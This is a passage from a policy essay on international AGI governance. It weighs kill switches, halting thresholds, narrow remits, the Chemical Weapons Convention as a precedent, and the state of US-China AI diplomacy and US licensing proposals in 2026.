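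A time limit prevents the founders' mistakes from becoming permanent and gives weaker members another chance to bargain. Forethought favours an interim arrangement partly because designing a good government for a world with AGI is very hard, and people should do it better after more thought and with AGI's help. A time limit can also help an organisation start quickly. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the fast interim agreements that favoured the United States were reached in exchange for a promise to renegotiate.

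Much depends on what happens if talks on new arrangements fail. If the old rules continue, the strongest member can delay for as long as those rules suit it. If the authority closes, any member can threaten to let it close, and states may secretly prepare for the race that would follow. Forethought's draft treaty sets a deadline for the new arrangements but no consequence for missing it.

The deadline may also come too late, since the draft allows up to five years after AGI is developed. If progress were as fast as Forethought fears, whoever controlled the project could be far stronger than the other members long before then, and would have little reason to make concessions. Five years would be much less dangerous for an inspectorate that owned no AI.

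Renegotiation could even make the authority stronger. Rost identifies several ways in which a capable authority's remit may grow:

- Legislators might see that it did its first job well and give it more, one lawful step at a time. A constitution that is hard to amend would slow this down.
- It might exceed its powers in a crisis, after which grateful governments approved what it had done. Rules for emergencies, written in advance, could help.
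- It might find that its problem was connected to others and claim those too. An independent body could decide where the boundary lay.

A scheduled renegotiation would be an obvious occasion for the first of these. Members could reduce the danger by requiring a large majority to widen the remit and letting it lapse unless they voted to renew it.

### Members who can halt the work

The multi-sovereign plan described earlier, which would concentrate most of the world's advanced computing power in a few places, relies more heavily on members' ability to stop the organisation. A large minority of states could vote to pause AI development even if the organisation wanted to continue. Perhaps 30 per cent of members, acting together, could also switch off its computers remotely. As a last resort, a country with the necessary weapons could destroy a facility alone. The facilities would be in remote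 places so that such an attack would kill few people.

This plan protects against a captured authority, a disloyal staff and a majority that supports them. It also makes stopping easier than starting, as Forethought's kill switches and divided weights would.

A low threshold has a price, which a simple calculation can illustrate. Suppose that each of nine governments has a 5 per cent chance each year of wanting a halt for selfish reasons, and a 50 per cent chance of being willing to act against a real abuse. If they decide independently, the results are:

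| Governments needed for a halt | Chance of a needless halt in a year | Chance of stopping a real abuse |
|---|---|---|
| One of nine | 37% | 99.8% |
| Three of nine | 0.8% | 91% |
| Six of nine | About 0.0001% | 25% |

With the made-up figures, the best threshold is about a third, close to the one in the multi-sovereign plan. But real governments do not decide independently. Allies might all hesitate to act against the United States, which would make a real abuse harder to stop, or a group of them might threaten a halt to get better terms.

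The power to halt also becomes harder to use as people come to depend on AI. If hospitals, power grids and armies all ran on the authority's models, switching them off could cost many lives, and a member might tolerate serious abuses to avoid that. A halt could also give the lead to a secret project elsewhere. The switches work only on computers that members can reach, so they would not stop someone who had already copied the weights to another site.

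Destroying a facility bypasses the authority's own controls, but only a few countries could do it. Those countries could also attack for selfish reasons, and the facility's remote location would make that easier. Weaker members would have to rely on the shared switches or on a powerful ally.

### Tyranny without an authority

Refusing to create an authority does not remove the danger of tyranny, because one company or state might still get the technology first. Forethought thinks an AGI built by a private company would by default obey either its chief executive or the company's governing bodies. A chief executive could mislead the board, make a secret deal with it or start ignoring it once the AI was powerful enough. Even if the company's rules held, its largest shareholders would have enormous power over everyone else.

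A government would probably intervene before a company got that far. Forethought expects this to produce a hasty national project without foreign partners. A consortium has a clear advantage over such a project, because other governments would have some means of resisting a leader who wanted to use AGI to become a dictator. By Pettit's standard, a single state with AGI would dominate every other country even if it never threatened them.

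The comparison is harder when the alternative is several well-regulated companies. Forethought admits that replacing them with one project could lead to concentration and abuse of power, and lists this among its main hesitations about its plan. If the companies stayed close in capability, none of them could rule the world, and a consortium would create a new danger. If one of them was going to pull far ahead anyway, it would be better for many governments to share control. The choice therefore depends largely on how quickly competitors can catch up, which nobody yet knows.

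Caplan would want strong evidence before anyone took the risk. In a later post, Econlib (2008), he gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. If the danger were the same every year, that would be about 0.5 per cent per century. But most of the danger might fall in this century if AI made such a government much easier to create. Caplan calls his estimate guesswork and says he has never lost a night's sleep over it, but he warns that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the reason for creating a world government that turned out worse than the threat.

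*Singleton* shows how to test whether a safeguard changes this choice. Suppose a world tyranny and the catastrophe an authority would prevent are equally bad, and the authority reduces the risk of the catastrophe by 3 percentage points. Without kill switches it adds 4 points to the risk of tyranny, and with them it adds 2, so it is worth creating only with the switches. If it reduced the risk of catastrophe by 10 points, it would be worth creating even without them, and if it reduced the risk by only 1 point, it would not be worth creating even with them.

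## Does a narrow remit make agreement and enforcement easier?

Kill switches, divided weights and time limits protect people only if states agree to create an authority and can make one another obey it. Supporters of a narrow remit expect it to make both agreement and enforcement easier.

### The case for starting with one field

States give up less to an authority limited to one specific danger than to a world government. They don't have to agree about religion or human rights before they agree that nobody should build a certain weapon, and each can support the rule out of self-interest. The United States, for example, can have a national security interest in AI safety without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026).

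Members of a narrow body don't need to share a way of life. Hooghe and colleagues found that task-specific organisations tend to have far more members than general-purpose ones. A body open to both democracies and dictatorships has a better chance of including every state that could build the weapon.

### What consent costs

The objection is that governments judge a concession by the importance of what they give up, not by the number of subjects it covers. States have followed a postal union's common rules for international mail since the 1870s, and few people have regarded this as a loss of sovereignty. A treaty on a weapon that decides wars would also cover only one subject, but a great power might rather give up its post office, airlines and fishing grounds than accept it.

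A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a government thinks that a share *w* of its future security and wealth depends on one field, and that it would lose this share by handing the field over. If the catastrophe would cost it everything, joining is worthwhile only if:

reduction in the chance of catastrophe > *w*

Two authorities that each cover a single technology could have to reduce the risk by very different amounts. For a weapon of little use, *w* might be 1 per cent, and the authority would have to reduce the risk by just over 1 percentage point. For a technology that the government expects to transform its army and economy, *w* might be 60 per cent, and the authority would have to reduce the risk by more than 60 points.

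The figures are invented, and the rule doesn't account for the rival. Much of the value of a powerful technology comes from having it when others don't, so a state loses less by giving it up if its rival does too. It then loses mainly its lead, so the leading state loses more from an equal ban than the one behind.

A narrow remit asks members to give up less if it leaves out the valuable part of the field. MIRI's draft agreement would let companies keep running existing models and building AI for medicine, so its members would give up much less than AI as a whole. The planners of 1946 had less scope to exempt atomic power, because the plants that would have supplied most of its fuel could also have supplied material for bombs.

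How much a government thinks it would lose under a ban also depends on whether it expects to be able to control the technology. Miotti thinks that nobody could control a superintelligence, and a government that agrees would expect to lose nothing worth having. A government that expects to control one would think it was giving up the most valuable machine ever made. The two governments could disagree completely about a treaty even if they interpreted its remit in exactly the same way.

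Even a very frightening technology may not bring states together, because the technologies that frighten governments most are often the ones that would give them the most power. Governments with a stronger reason to sign an agreement would therefore also give up more by signing it. Agreement should be easiest on weapons that are horrible but not very useful.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons come close to that description. Troops can wear masks and suits, the wind can blow the gas back, and the great powers have nuclear weapons to deter attacks. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks.

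The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and more than 190 states have joined it, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Article I bans members from ever making, holding, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. India copied the article into its own law in *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Most of this had belonged to Russia and the United States, which finished destroying their stocks five years and eleven years, respectively, after their final deadline.

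The convention covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including poisons that nobody has invented yet. But the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which supervises it, does not run the chemical industry. Private companies still make phosgene, which killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, for use in making plastics. A member state may keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection. The consultants of 1946, by contrast, wanted an international agency to take over the equivalent work on atomic explosives.

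The OPCW checks members' declarations and regularly inspects the declared sites. It can also investigate alleged attacks and, at a member's request, carry out a "challenge inspection" (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025).

Challenge inspections are meant to find secret factories. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the convention gives the accused state no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and no great power has a veto. In 1946 Gromyko refused any weakening of the veto on security questions, so its absence here is good evidence that a narrow remit can help states accept intrusive rules.

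The accused state can still delay an inspection. The treaty's verification rules, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, require inspectors to arrive as quickly as possible, but let the host dispute the boundary of the area they want to search. The host has up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them into that area, and it can cover sensitive equipment. Four and a half days is a short time to dismantle a nerve-agent plant and remove every trace, but it would be plenty of time to copy an AI model's weights to another site and wipe the original computers. The US Congress weakened the system further in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

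No member appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but did not request one. An accuser may fear that an inspection will find nothing and so clear the accused, that it will reveal a spy's information, or that the accused will demand an inspection in return.

In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. The OPCW investigated several earlier attacks through a different process and found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces were responsible. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the OPCW's secretariat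 had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. In 2021, more than three years after those attacks, the other members suspended Syria's right to vote.

The great powers that gave up chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention have kept their nuclear ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 commits them to negotiate on nuclear disarmament, but none of the five nuclear powers it recognises has disarmed. Both treaties cover a single kind of weapon, so their narrow scope cannot explain the difference, and how much each weapon matters to its owners explains it much better.

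A narrow remit can also discourage states from joining. Egypt has refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention while Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For Egypt, a treaty on chemical weapons alone would leave Israel's nuclear weapons untouched, much as an atomic treaty in 1946 would have left the Soviet army untouched.

### The leader's consent

To create an authority over AI, the leading state and its main rival would both have to agree to it. Together they would have to hold everyone else to the rules, and somebody would have to be able to punish a violator that had nuclear weapons.

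The United States leads in AI, with the best Chinese models some months behind. To win American consent, Forethought would give the United States a majority of the votes in its proposed AGI consortium. The United States would also share the cost of training, recruit foreign researchers more easily and get the newest chips first. If that were not enough, the other founders could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, supply China instead or close their markets to American AI. Forethought even mentions cyberattacks and war. It suggests that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up little.

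Forethought expects the politics of a consortium to depend on what American leaders believe about AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity, sharing the cost is one of a consortium's main attractions. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will accept much larger costs, and other countries will be readier to carry out extreme threats. Forethought thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first belief, but that a consortium is more likely if they hold the second.

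The second belief also makes sole control of AI look more valuable, an effect Forethought understates. An American president who expected AGI to decide the future of the world would have the strongest reason yet to refuse any real limit on American control. *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the plan, concedes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept foreign-controlled kill switches. It offers a weaker alternative, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

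A narrow remit therefore makes the leading country only a little more likely to consent. Forethought's offer is attractive to Washington because it gives the United States control, but each extra American vote makes the authority less able to restrain the United States.

### The rival's consent

An arrangement under which the leading country gives up little tends to require large concessions from its rival. Under a limit on training like the one in MIRI's draft, China could catch up to the limit and the United States would lose much of its lead. In a consortium with an American majority, China would have to stop its own frontier training while a body it did not control moved further ahead. Both plans cover only AI, but they would require very different concessions from China.

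Chinese commentators have already expressed this fear. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a warning from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke wants to keep the talks separate from the two countries' economic competition, so that neither side uses catastrophic risks as bargaining chips.

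That separation should work for measures that require little sacrifice, such as telling each other about accidents. But a state that gives up something decisive will want something in return, and the obvious compensation lies outside the remit. China, for instance, might ask the United States to lift its restrictions on chip exports. The two governments have so far avoided such bargains. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* described a new trade board for "non-sensitive goods" that left chips, AI and military technology "outside the room".

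### Holding outsiders to the rules

A narrow remit helps most with countries that refuse to join. Members need to control only the few supplies that an outsider cannot do without. Since 2000, the Chemical Weapons Convention has barred members from trading one class of chemicals with non-members, which gives chemical companies in those countries a reason to favour joining. For AI, members could withhold advanced chips and the machines that make them.

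Withholding AI chips from non-members works much better if China is a member, because China makes its own chips and could sell them to other countries that stayed out. Forethought would go further and cut off all AI-related trade with countries that break the training limit. If companies came to use AI in making most goods, that penalty would amount to a general embargo, and an authority over one technology would be deciding which countries could take part in the world economy.

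### Punishing a nuclear-armed violator

Acheson argued in 1946 that nobody could punish a great power without being ready for war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has not solved this problem. Under the convention, the gravest cases go to the UN, where any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a punishment. In November 2017 Russia used its veto to end the work of investigators who were identifying those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

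Four months later, Britain accused Russia itself of poisoning a former spy and his daughter in Salisbury with a nerve agent. Russia denied it. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats, and in 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council. These penalties were embarrassing, but they could hardly have stopped a government that thought its survival was at stake. When states have bombed another country to stop its nuclear programme, as in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, the target had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

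A narrow demand should be easier to obey. If the other members insisted only that Russia close one data centre, its leaders could comply and keep their territory, their army and their jobs. This helps when the forbidden activity has little value. But if the leaders believed that the data centre was about to give them a decisive lead, or that a rival was secretly building one too, closing it might seem as bad as losing a war. A narrow remit would then do very little to persuade them, so it helps least with the technologies that most need control.

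### What the United States and China have put in writing

American and Chinese leaders met three times in 2026. In May they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, which Beijing confirmed (*China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*, The Standard). The first session had taken place by 24 September, when *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public.

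Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced the clearest written commitment. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains one item on AI, under which the two countries would hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same but calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Neither text mentions inspections, a new organisation or limits on training.

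The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The official Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), contains only a general call to keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither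 side had explained how the agreement would work. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

On the day the American and Chinese governments discussed AI risks in Shenzhen, a new American rule took effect that tightened control over Chinese companies' supply of computing power. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power, wherever the centres are. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the rule.

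### Pacing and licensing in the United States

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treated their statements as new commitments. Amodei then outlined a law for the leading laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

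*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) describes a fourth proposal, a ban. None had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Main measures | Who would act |
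|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | An international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development | The US government, working with others |
| Amodei's outline | Risk assessments, outside tests, power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | The US government, with evaluators inside laboratories |
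| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Commerce Department regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for harm, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Commerce Department regulator |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development | A new US Department of Artificial Intelligence |

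Companies would keep their models and data centres under all of these proposals. A licensing law could still make a treaty easier, since a government that already knows who is training which models has more to show foreign inspectors. Miotti and ControlAI recommended passing the licensing law first and then agreeing a treaty. But a licensing law would not commit the United States to letting the inspectors in.

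### No government backs an international owner

Chinese officials have become more explicit about the danger. China's economic planning agency promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned the same month that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, 2026). If China's leaders share that fear, they may see less to lose from a ban on superintelligence. The essay is weak evidence that they do, and it did not commit China to any limit.

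China has shown more interest than the United States in new international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help more countries use AI. The proposal did not give the organization an exclusive right to build anything. Two months later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

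No government appears to have backed an international owner of advanced AI, or a consortium with the sole right to build it. The political support that exists is for dialogue, national licensing and a slower pace, which fit an inspectorate much better than a monopoly. Even an inspectorate would need the United States and China to let foreign officials into their most valuable data centres, and neither has offered that.
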